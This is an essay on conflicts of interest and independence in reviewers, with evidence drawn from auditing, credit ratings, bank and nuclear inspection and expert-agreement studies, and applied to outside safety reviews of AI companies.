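Reviewers can also have a conflict of interest when the readers of their reviews pay them. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, studied Egan-Jones, a credit rating agency that investors pay, and found that it tended to upgrade bonds with higher returns. Regulations make some investors hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so an investor who wants a risky, high-return bond benefits if its rating is generous. A government that paid for AI reviews might also want a lenient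 verdict, for example if it planned to use the model itself.

Inspections of working conditions show a similar pattern. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when someone on the audit team had visited the supplier before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

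These are correlations, and some have explanations other than a conflict of interest. A supplier that an auditor has already visited may have fixed the problems found the first time, and suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from the rest in other ways. The result for training suggests that a team with no ties to a factory can still miss violations because it doesn't know what to look for.

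### Does disclosure help?

The most common response to a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts includes some form of disclosure. Disclosure is easy, and it doesn't require anyone to give up a fee or a friendship.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that people who learn about an adviser's conflict generally don't discount the advice enough. They also found that advisers who have disclosed a conflict may exaggerate more, because they feel they have given fair warning or because they expect the listener to discount what they say. Suppose an adviser with a hidden conflict overstates a value by 4 points, and the listener believes it. If disclosure leads the adviser to overstate by 8 points and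 the listener to subtract only 2, the listener's error grows from 4 points to 6.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also put pressure on the person receiving the advice. Sunita Sah and others have found that disclosure may lower people's trust in advice while making them feel more obliged to follow it. Rejecting the advice after a disclosure can seem like accusing the adviser of dishonesty.

Later experiments give mixed results on how serious these problems are. In some, feedback, penalties or social norms reduced the harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. They think disclosed conflicts remain dangerous in fields such as medicine. Cain has argued this for years, so he isn't neutral, but the point is a good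 one, because a sincere expert's slight bias is harder for a listener to spot and reject than a deliberate lie.

Concern for reputation doesn't reliably stop a conflict of interest from biasing advice. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran an experiment in which advisers with a reputation to protect told clients about the value of jars of coins. They conclude that compulsory disclosure of conflicts can still make matters worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. The second conclusion assumes clients want accurate advice. An AI developer choosing among reviewers may prefer a favourable verdict, and competition would then reward leniency, as it did among Gujarat's auditors.

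Reviewers should still disclose their conflicts of interest. Disclosure is most useful before a review begins, when whoever appoints the reviewers can choose someone else. Readers who learn from the finished review that the reviewer has friends at the company will know to be careful, but not how much the friendship changed the verdict.

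## Do auditor rotation and other independence rules work?

Disclosure leaves a conflict of interest in place and relies on readers to allow for it. Financial regulators have gone further by limiting how long an auditor may keep a client, what else the auditor may sell to that client, and who at the client hires the auditor. Countries adopted these rules at different times, and some later dropped them, so researchers can compare audits done with and without them.

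The best-known rule is rotation. Under partner rotation, a new person from the same audit firm must take over leading the audit after a fixed number of years. Under firm rotation, a new firm must take over.

Rotation could make auditors more independent but also make audits worse. A new auditor has no earlier decisions to defend and probably no friends at the client. A firm that will soon have to leave has less future income to protect by being lenient, and it has a reason to be careful because its successor will go through its work. But in the first year, an auditor may not know which subsidiary keeps poor records or which manager tends to be optimistic, and may miss errors that the previous auditor would have caught.

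### What the rules require

In the United States, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, tightened partner rotation. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) explains that partners could previously lead an audit for up to seven years and return after two. Now the lead partner and the partner who reviews the lead's work must both step down after five years and stay away for five, but their firm may stay indefinitely. The Act also created an audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which raised the idea of mandatory firm rotation in 2011. The House of Representatives voted in 2013 to forbid it, and the board soon dropped the idea.

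A 2014 European Union regulation, which took effect in 2016, requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change their audit firm after ten years and their lead audit partner after seven, according to *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations?* (Federsel, 2024). The firm may return after four years and the partner after three. Member states can let a firm stay for up to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender, or 24 if two firms share it. Countries have used these options differently, so the actual limit varies a lot.

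Italy has required firm rotation since 1975, which is why much of the evidence comes from there. South Korea introduced it in 2006 and abandoned it a few years later. Under a reform that took effect in 2018, a listed Korean company chooses its auditor for six years, and then the regulator chooses for the next three. This goes further than rotation because, like the factories in the Gujarat experiment, the company temporarily loses the power to pick a lenient auditor.

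### Replacing the partner

The most favourable evidence on partner rotation comes from China, where partners must step down after five years. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) had access to Chinese records of audit adjustments, which outsiders normally can't see. These are the corrections that an auditor makes a company accept before it publishes its accounts. Adjustments were more frequent in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. This suggests that departing partners correct remaining problems before a successor arrives, and that the successor notices problems they missed.

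Rotating audit partners may help more where other checks are weak. *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality* (Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu, 2014) found that audits of 273 Chinese listed companies improved for three years after a mandatory change of partner. The improvement was largest in provinces with less developed legal institutions and more competition between audit firms, and absent where legal institutions were more developed or a few large firms dominated the market.

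Gipper and colleagues found little benefit from rotating lead partners in the United States. They used confidential PCAOB data on 3,333 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014, including 3,852 changes of lead partner. Audit quality can't be observed directly, so they used many indirect measures. One was the size of a company's unexplained accruals, the part of its reported profit that isn't explained by its cash flow or the nature of its business. Large unexplained accruals can be a sign that managers are manipulating profits. Other measures included restatements (corrections to published accounts) and faults that PCAOB inspectors found in the audit.

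On average, audit quality didn't decline over a partner's five years, and a new partner brought little improvement. The one exception was that companies announced more restatements in the first two years after a change, perhaps because new partners found their predecessors' mistakes. The sample was large enough to detect a change in accruals of less than 0.1% of a company's assets per year of the partner's tenure, or less than $1 million for a company with $1 billion in assets. The version published in 2021, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, reaches the same conclusion.

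The effect is probably small partly because rotation replaces only a small part of the team. At the median client, the lead partner worked 293 hours, about 4.5% of the total. Gipper and colleagues also found signs that, at larger clients, the next partner had been "shadowing" the outgoing one before taking over. Shadowing helps the new partner learn about the client, but also gives them time to pick up their predecessor's opinions.

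The five-year limit may still be useful despite these results. If a relationship takes ten years to become harmful, the limit would have prevented the harm, and the American data would look as they do. Gipper and colleagues offer this as one explanation, along with the strict oversight and risk of lawsuits that American auditors already face. Partner rotation is also cheap. Auditors work more hours and charge less in the first year, then recover the cost over the rest of the partner's term.

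### Replacing the firm

Mandatory rotation of audit firms raised costs in Italy. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, found that Italian audit firms charged 7% more than normal in their final year with a client. Their successors charged 16% less than normal in the first year but worked 17% more hours, so they earned about 28% less per hour (0.84 ÷ 1.17 = 0.72). In later years, they charged enough to more than recover the discount. The quality of audited profits was also lower in a firm's first three years with a client than in later years. The researchers conclude that the Italian evidence doesn't support mandatory rotation.

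But another Italian study suggests that rotation may have caused part of that later improvement. Italian audit firms served three-year terms and could be reappointed twice, for a maximum of nine years. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016) reasoned in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* that an audit firm has an incentive to please the client during the first two terms, because it wants to be reappointed, but not during the third. Audit quality was best in the third term, according to Bocconi University's *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation*.

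By the third term, a firm knows the client well and can no longer win another term by being lenient. Either fact could explain better audits, and comparing early and late years under the same rule can't show which one does. Rotation causes the improvement if it comes from the firm having to leave, but if it comes from knowing the client, replacing the firm loses that knowledge.

Italy, which already required firm rotation, began requiring partner rotation in 2006, so the two rules could be compared. Pettinicchio (2020), in *Empirical evidence*, summarises a study with Jo Horton and Gilad Livne that found audits improved after a change of partner but did not improve further after a change of firm. Investors also seemed to trust reported profits more after a partner change. Pettinicchio cautions that partner rotation might work this well only because firm rotation also exists.

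Federsel found nearly the opposite with a different measure. European auditors must list the issues that needed the most attention, known as key audit matters. In 6,103 annual observations of companies in 29 countries from 2018 to 2022, the list changed considerably when a new firm took over and only slightly when a new partner did. The effect lasted only for the year of the change. A new firm evidently looks at different things, but it may not find more errors. The list may change because the firm uses a different standard list of risks, or because it doesn't yet know which of the client's risks matter most. The Italian study measured something closer to the result of the audit, so both findings can be right.

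American companies change audit firms by choice, and when they do, the new firm's fresh eyes and inexperience with the client may both affect the audit. Gipper and colleagues found that in the new firm's first year, PCAOB inspectors were more likely to find faults in the audit, and the auditor was more likely to report serious weaknesses in the client's financial controls. They think unfamiliarity with the client probably explains both results. The faults suggest inexperience, but the reported weaknesses could equally be problems that the previous firm had stopped noticing. Accountancy Age's *Study backs fears over auditor rotation* reports that Italy's stock market regulator also cautioned audit firms most often in their first year with a company.

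The strongest argument for firm rotation is that a firm may keep approving its own mistakes. CPA Practice Advisor (2018) describes American research which found that misstatements lasted longer when the same firm had audited the company for a long time. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act reduced this effect by about half. An auditor who accepted a doubtful figure last year can't reject it this year without admitting a mistake, and a new partner from the same firm might be reluctant to embarrass a colleague.

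The results in South Korea were less encouraging. Audit hours and fees rose under compulsory firm rotation, while measured quality didn't change significantly (Kwon, Lim and Simnett 2014). *The audit mandatory rotation rule* (Cameran, Negri and Pettinicchio 2015), a review of the international evidence, says that research had not shown the benefits to outweigh the costs. The review appeared in a journal run by an institute of EY, a large audit firm that stood to lose clients under rotation rules. But the independent studies since then haven't settled the question either.

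The EU also hoped that firm rotation would help smaller audit firms compete with the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment* compares companies covered by the rule with unlisted European companies, American companies and companies in Italy, which already had rotation. It estimates that the rule did little or nothing to reduce the largest firms' dominance. With so few qualified AI reviewers, compulsory rotation might mostly move developers between the same few reviewers.

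### Why long tenure and good audits can go together

Many early studies simply compared long-serving auditors with new ones, which can be misleading because well-run companies tend to keep their auditors while troubled ones fall out with theirs. The long-serving auditors often looked better, and opponents of rotation took this as evidence that experience improves audits.

Suppose there are 100 companies of each kind, and an auditor's experience with a client makes no difference at all:

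| | Chance of a faulty audit each year | Chance of changing auditor each year | Still with the same auditor after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 well-run companies | 2% | 5% | 77 |
| 100 troubled companies | 10% | 30% | 17 |

In the first year, 6% of audits are faulty. Among the 94 companies that still have the same auditor five years later, the rate is only about 3.4% ((77 × 0.02 + 17 × 0.10) ÷ 94). The rate is lower only because most of the troubled companies left the group, but it can look as if auditors became much better with experience.

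In Gipper and colleagues' simplest comparison, audits seemed to improve the longer a partner stayed with a client. The improvement was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for the client's risk, changes in its business and how long the audit firm had worked for it. They also found more restatements and inspection faults before partners left early without an obvious reason such as retirement. Audit firms apparently move some partners off clients because their work is poor, which leaves the better partners with longer tenures.

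Restatements also reflect only the errors that somebody finds. If a long-serving auditor overlooks an error, their record stays clean until someone else finds it. If a new auditor finds it, the company restates its accounts, which may make the year it changed auditors look worse even though the accounts are now more accurate.

Compulsory rotation gives researchers a fairer comparison than voluntary changes of auditor, because the auditor leaves on a fixed schedule. But when a whole country adopts a rule at once, there may be no similar companies left to compare with, and the rule's effects will be hard to separate from those of any other reform in the same year.

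### Consulting bans and fee caps

In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act now bans audit firms from selling certain services to the listed companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuations, legal work and the design of accounting software. Without the ban, an auditor who designed a client's accounting software would have to judge whether it works. A client can also punish a strict auditor by buying less consulting from it, without the publicity that comes with dismissing an auditor.

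There is less evidence for the ban than these arguments suggest. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) studied companies' purchases before the ban and found no clear link between restatements and buying software design or internal audit services from the auditor. Companies that bought tax advice from their auditor had fewer restatements. Careful companies may buy more tax advice, so this doesn't show that the advice improved their accounts. But if consulting routinely corrupted audits, this study should probably have found a clearer pattern.

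The better reason to ban consulting is that the advisers in the company-valuation experiments favoured their own side even when they received a fixed fee. A ban prevents this bias, while a cap on consulting fees only limits it.

The EU bans auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and limits fees for the remaining services to 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years. A firm that earns €1 million a year from an audit can therefore sell the client up to €700,000 of other permitted work. If a single client provides more than 15% of a firm's total income for three years in a row, the firm must tell the client's audit committee, which must consider whether the firm is still independent.

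A limit based on the whole firm's income can fail to reflect the pressure on the partner who leads the audit. Enron provided well under 2% of Arthur Andersen's revenue, far below the EU's 15% threshold. But the average lead partner in Gipper and colleagues' data handled only two listed companies and five other clients. Losing one of them could damage that partner's career even if it barely affected the firm's income. Someone who leads the evaluation of an AI developer at a large consultancy could face the same pressure.

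### Cooling-off periods and audit committees

Some cooling-off periods restrict reviewers from going to work for the organisations they review. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, an accounting firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or head of finance worked on that company's audit for the firm during the previous year. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient towards other likely employers. This shows that reviewers can be tempted to favour future employers, but it doesn't show how long a waiting period would have to be to remove that temptation. A long wait could also discourage experts from becoming reviewers.

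Another kind of rule stops a partner from returning to an old client too soon. China requires a gap of only two years, and *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* suggests this is too short. Returning partners tended to treat their former clients more favourably. Companies were also more likely to get their old partner back if the replacement had just made them accept large corrections, which suggests some were trying to escape a stricter auditor. The evidence comes from one country, but it favours gaps closer to the five years required in the United States.

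The Sarbanes–Oxley Act also took the choice of auditor away from a company's executives and gave it to an audit committee of independent directors. This makes sense because executives prepare the accounts the auditor checks. In practice, executives have kept some influence. When Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright (2010) interviewed experienced auditors, many said that management was still the driving force in appointing and dismissing auditors.

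A committee of directors is a weaker safeguard for AI safety than for accounts. Shareholders lose money when a company's accounts turn out to be false, so directors who represent them usually want an accurate audit. But if a dangerous AI system harms people outside the company, shareholders may bear only a small part of the harm, so even a fully independent committee could prefer a lenient reviewer.

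### Inspecting the auditors

Public inspection is the best supported of these rules. The PCAOB inspects every year the audit firms that have at least 100 listed clients, and it inspects most others at least once every three years. Its inspectors review the files of selected audits, and it publishes a report on each firm.

Foreign companies listed in the United States all need an auditor registered with the PCAOB, but some countries refused to let the board's inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016) compared the auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. The auditors it could inspect warned more often that a client might fail, reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, and allowed less manipulation of profits. The two groups had been similar before inspections began, so existing differences between the countries are an unlikely explanation.

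The Gujarat experiment supports the same conclusion, although back-checks were only one of its four changes. Inspection may work better than rotation because it gives an auditor a reason to be accurate every year, while rotation mainly affects the years around a change of auditor.

Inspectors can also be lenient, and recent events at the PCAOB have raised that possibility. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed that part. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, then replaced all but one of its members and cut its budget, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026).

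In August 2026 the board published surprisingly good results for the Big Four. Inspectors found that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence in 8% of the audits they examined in 2025, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in both 2022 and 2023. EY's rate fell from 37% to 28% and then to 5%. The blog's author calculates that the drop from 20% to 8% had about a 1-in-14,000 chance of happening at random, and suspects that the board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings before publication.

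That suspicion is plausible, but the author admits that it is speculative because the law keeps the process secret. The calculation rules out luck only if inspectors chose audits similarly in both years, and the PCAOB doesn't choose them at random. Inspectors who picked safer audits in 2025 would have found fewer faults without anyone removing a finding. The audits may also have improved, since the rate was already falling. In 2025 the board published a staff study to explain the previous year's smaller improvement, and a similar study in 2026 would have made the new figures more convincing.

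The board's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. Such experience helps a regulator understand the work it inspects, but it can also make the regulator look less independent. In June 2026, Logothetis set out plans to focus inspections on each firm's quality control system and to use individual audits mainly to check whether that system works. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, he argues that a small, non-random set of audits gives an incomplete picture of a firm.

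He is right about the sample. But a firm can have good procedures on paper and still do careless audits, so the change would be risky if it led inspectors to review far fewer audits. Logothetis says inspectors will still review individual audits, and may sometimes review more of them. Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, thinks the new approach could be tougher on audit firms, according to *AIA Conversation with SEC Leaders*, a summary by the Center for Audit Quality, the audit industry's own association.

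The board has also proposed dropping a 2024 requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Removing this independent check seems strange if inspectors are going to rely more on firms' quality control. The SEC is also reviewing its auditor independence rules. Hohl has denied that it plans to weaken them, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (2026).

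### Inspectors who work inside

Some government inspectors spend months or years inside the organisations they inspect. They can see far more than a visitor, but they also have more time to make friends with the staff and get used to their way of doing things.

Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators with bank examiners, whose consistency can be measured thanks to an unusual American rule. State and federal examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months, and rate them on the same scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Because the schedule is fixed, a bank can't call in the friendlier examiner when it is in trouble. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) uses this rotation to compare the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same bank.

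Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. Under federal examiners, banks also reported worse loans and lower profits, and held more capital to cover losses.

The federal examiners could have been too harsh, so the gap alone doesn't show who was right. But where state examiners were more lenient compared with federal ones, banks failed more often and were less likely to repay government aid. This correlation suggests that the leniency did harm, though the places may differ in other ways.

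Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks, so a cooling-off period would probably not have helped. State regulators seem to have been lenient mainly because they cared more about the local economy, and they may also have had fewer resources. Replacing one state examiner with another wouldn't have fixed either problem. Alternating between two institutions with different priorities at least revealed their disagreement.

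Unlike these examiners, who came and went, American nuclear inspectors are based at the plants they inspect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors, usually two or more, at every operating nuclear power plant. They are government employees with offices at the plant, and the NRC normally limits each of them to seven years there. As in auditing, the limit is a compromise, because inspectors need time to learn how a plant works but may become too comfortable with the people who run it. The choice of seven years seems to rest on judgement, since there is no equivalent of the banking study to show whether four years or ten would be better.

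Resident inspectors can still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole almost through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage built up over several years while NRC inspectors were stationed at the plant. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have identified or prevented the corrosion, and that its inspections had given it inaccurate and incomplete information about the plant's safety.

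## How far do experts agree when the thing reviewed is an AI system?

AI reviewers might disagree even more than journal and grant reviewers do, because they often have to decide for themselves what counts as safe enough. Bank and nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can usually work from detailed written rules. Few studies have measured how much AI reviewers disagree, and most of them cover simpler judgements than whether to release a model.

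### Company disclosures and promises

Reviewers agree most when they look for something specific. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rates AI companies on what they disclose, such as how much computing power they used to train a model. Two researchers separately decided whether each of 13 companies met each of 100 criteria. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used a similar method to check whether 16 companies had publicly shown that they were keeping their promises to the US government.

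| | *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* | *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements made by both scorers | 1,300 | 480 |
| Share marked "yes" | about 31% | 53% |
| Raw agreement | 89% | 76% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 57% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.75 | 0.51 |

These kappas are estimates because they assume that both scorers said "yes" equally often. Both are still well above the kappa of about 0.33 for the NeurIPS committees. The White House study attributes much of its disagreement to vague wording. For example, companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, and the researchers had to work out what would count as evidence of that.

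Two scorers could agree and still be wrong about what a company had disclosed. In the transparency index, the average score rose by almost 10 points out of 100 after the companies saw their first scores and replied. That is about 126 points across the 13 companies, nearly as many as the 138 judgements on which the two scorers had disagreed. Some of the increase came from companies disclosing more, but some probably came from documents that both scorers had missed.

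Nobody outside the project can check how far the graders agreed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies from A to F in six areas. It publishes the averages but keeps individual grades confidential. An average of C could mean that every grader gave a C, or that some gave an A and others an F.

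The experts could also decide for themselves how much each indicator mattered, and not all of them graded every area. If a company got a lower grade in one area than in another, the graders there may just have been harsher. All the experts worked from evidence that the Future of Life Institute had compiled, mostly from public information. The institute says it had to assume that companies' official reports were true, so the experts could all agree on a grade and be wrong for the same reason.

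### Compliance with the law

Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *AIReg-Bench*, asked six people with legal training, from law students to qualified lawyers, to judge documents about 120 fictional AI systems. Three of them read each document and scored from 1 to 5 how likely the system was to comply with one article of the EU's AI Act. Their agreement was 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for any number of reviewers. That is just under the 0.67 that researchers often treat as the minimum for drawing conclusions.

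Experts would probably agree less about real documents. The researchers had a language model write these documents and told it to make about a third of the systems compliant and the rest noncompliant. This created large differences between systems, which makes agreement easier. A real company is also unlikely to describe its own violations so openly. Even with these documents, one credit-scoring system received scores of 1, 5 and 5.

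Much of the disagreement came from two scorers, one generally harsh and the other generally lenient. Without them, alpha would have been 0.79. Marino and colleagues rightly kept their scores, since removing the people who disagree most will almost always raise agreement. Among Norwegian grant reviewers, by contrast, differences in harshness explained almost none of the disagreement. Perhaps people applying a new law haven't yet developed a shared idea of what a 3 or a 4 means. If so, some of this disagreement should be fixable.

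Like kappa, alpha can be low even when reviewers usually agree. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) describes a tool that extracts facts about an AI system from its documentation to work out which legal requirements apply. Five experts checked 15 of these facts and said "yes, this is right" in 62 of 72 answers, yet alpha was −0.03. When 86% of answers are "yes", two answers picked at random will match about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²), and the experts did no better than that. Most of them approved every fact, but those who objected tended to object to different ones.

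### Harmful replies

Experts agree much less about whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies by four AI models to invented messages from people with mental health problems. They practised together for 90 minutes, then separately scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight scales. The ICC for a single psychiatrist was 0.19 for how severe the harm could be and 0.16 for how likely it was. On the other scales it ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, so these specialists agreed no better than journal and grant reviewers usually do.

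The experts disagreed somewhat more about some of the most dangerous cases. Their scores differed from the mean by an average of 0.60 points for replies that risked encouraging suicide, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD.

The ICC was lowest for ratings of how clearly a reply acknowledged the limits of AI. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2, and explained in an interview that a high score required the reply to remind users that it came from an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that the other gave a 4.

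Jafari and colleagues regard this as a conflict of values that averaging cannot resolve. They are right that the average, about 3, represents a standard neither psychiatrist holds. But this conflict looks easy to settle, because whoever commissions the review can decide whether a reminder is necessary. The psychiatrists would then probably agree about which replies contain one. Their disagreement about harm would be harder to settle, because no rule can list every reply that might hurt a suicidal person.

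The ICCs may also overstate the disagreement about harm, as they may have for the NIH applications that had all won funding. Even the stricter psychiatrist's average was above 4.7 out of 5 on both harm scales, so nearly every reply must have received a similar score.

Agreement can vary a lot within a single study. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated chatbots' emotional support. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on how much a reply soothed the user but only 0.40 on how much it endorsed what the user said, although the second figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.04–0.64).

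### Estimates of risk

Reviewers of the most advanced models have to judge what a test result implies about real-world harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure for this from SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. Experts first make estimates alone, then see everyone's estimates, discuss the main disagreements and estimate again. They don't have to reach a consensus.

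In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts estimated how much AI would help criminals carry out ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. They predicted how the risk would change if AI could solve increasingly hard test problems. The correlation between an expert's estimates and the group's consensus ranged from 0.08 to 0.80, with an average of 0.38. One expert gave the same estimate however hard the problems were, implying that the test results are irrelevant. The correlation compares only the order of the estimates, so experts with a high correlation could still disagree about the size of the risk.

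Experts may also misunderstand what they are estimating. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), only seven experts completed every task, and the researchers had to discard data from two people who had misread the question, which discussions after the workshop confirmed. A company that relied on one expert's written estimate might never notice such a mistake.

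Experts can assess cyberattacks more easily than biological attacks, because they can consult decades of records about real cyber incidents. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that no similar record exists for biological attacks, so experts have to imagine attacks that have never happened. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, found more disagreement about risks with no track record, such as AI systems pursuing goals that their developers didn't intend, than about risks like cybercrime. The experts' median estimates of harm were mostly close to "substantial", but they disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was.

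No published study seems to have asked several experts to separately judge the same safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reported no known standard guidelines for how AI developers should decide how confident to be in a safety case. An expert's verdict on a safety case combines many of the judgements described above, but nobody knows whether experts' disagreements on those judgements would add up or cancel out.

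### Different analyses of the same evidence

Experts who have the same evidence and make no mistakes can still reach different answers because they analyse it differently. Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues showed this in *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018). They gave 29 teams of researchers the same data on football matches and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to those with light skin.

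Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players, and nine found no significant effect. The estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players (an odds ratio of 0.89) to almost three times the odds (2.93), with a median of 1.31. The teams used different statistical methods and adjusted for 21 different combinations of other factors, such as a player's position. The teams' expertise, their earlier beliefs and other teams' ratings of the quality of their analysis each explained little of the variation.

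Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl reanalysed the data in 2021 and argued that the estimates varied partly because the question was ambiguous, so the teams were in effect answering different questions. The estimates varied much less once the question was precise. This makes the experiment less alarming for science in general, but it is still a warning for AI safety, where questions such as "is the risk low?" are much vaguer than the one about red cards.

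Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 4 of 100 attempts. One team reports a success rate of 4%. Another points out that a criminal could try ten times, and reports a 34% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.96¹⁰). Both calculations are correct, but a company with a 10% limit would release the model based on the first figure and hold it back based on the second.

Published ratings of AI companies already differ for this reason. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies for managing catastrophic risk, giving Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they counted only firm commitments in the policies themselves, while other raters also considered things like safety research. Either approach is reasonable,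 but readers can't tell which one was used from a headline that ranks companies on "safety".

The study can't show how much of the gap comes from individual judgement because it has no independent scores to compare. One researcher scored each item first, and others then reviewed those scores and may have anchored on them.

### Should reviewers publish their evidence?

If an answer depends on how the reviewers analysed the evidence, outsiders need to see the evidence to judge the answer. This is part of Cotra's case for treating the risk of losing control of AI as an open scientific problem rather than something ready to be audited. Companies' claims about this risk are too vague to verify, and no company covers all the important questions. If outside investigators published their evidence, readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they wouldn't have to trust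 their judgement on difficult scientific questions.

Cotra expects three benefits. AI companies could learn from one another's safety methods, which are hard to share privately because of legal and social barriers between competitors. Scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less than company staff from rapid progress, could help set safety standards. Readers could also tell which evaluators are competent, making it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly ones. This last benefit seems the most important, because reviewers may never learn from events whether they were right about a catastrophic risk.

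METR tried to follow this principle in its August 2026 report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The report has an appendix on its methods, but METR didn't publish its code or prompts. Cotra, who works there, thinks a careful reader's "interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine". That may be true of the evidence in the report, but readers can't fully rerun the analysis with different choices, as the teams that studied red cards could.

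Some evidence is too dangerous to publish. A detailed account of how a model helped testers plan a biological attack could help a real attacker. The study of White House promises gave companies low marks for disclosing how they protect their models from theft, but conceded that full disclosure could make theft easier. Publishing a safety test also lets developers train their models to pass it.

Other evidence is valuable to competitors, which partly weakens Cotra's argument, because details that let a rival copy a company's safety methods may also help the rival build a more capable model. Companies that expect everything to be published may give investigators less access, and a public report based on little access could be worse than a confidential one based on a lot. Cotra accepts that full transparency isn't possible.

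Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* suggests letting a company remove dangerous details from its risk report, as long as it marks any removal that makes the risk harder to judge. Outside experts with no conflict of interest would read the full version and say publicly whether the company had removed key evidence.

That would stop a company from hiding bad news, and the experts would have a narrower question to answer than whether the model is safe. But readers would again have to rely on the judgement of a few people, because deciding which evidence is important is part of the analysis. They would have to rely on it most for biological weapons, where experts have the least data and much of the evidence has to stay secret.

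## How independent are the outside reviews of leading AI companies?

METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, probably the longest public record of an outsider checking an AI company's account of its own risks. The reviews differ in how much METR could see and how much control Anthropic had over the published text. METR takes no money from AI companies, so payment doesn't explain these differences.

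### The first three reviews

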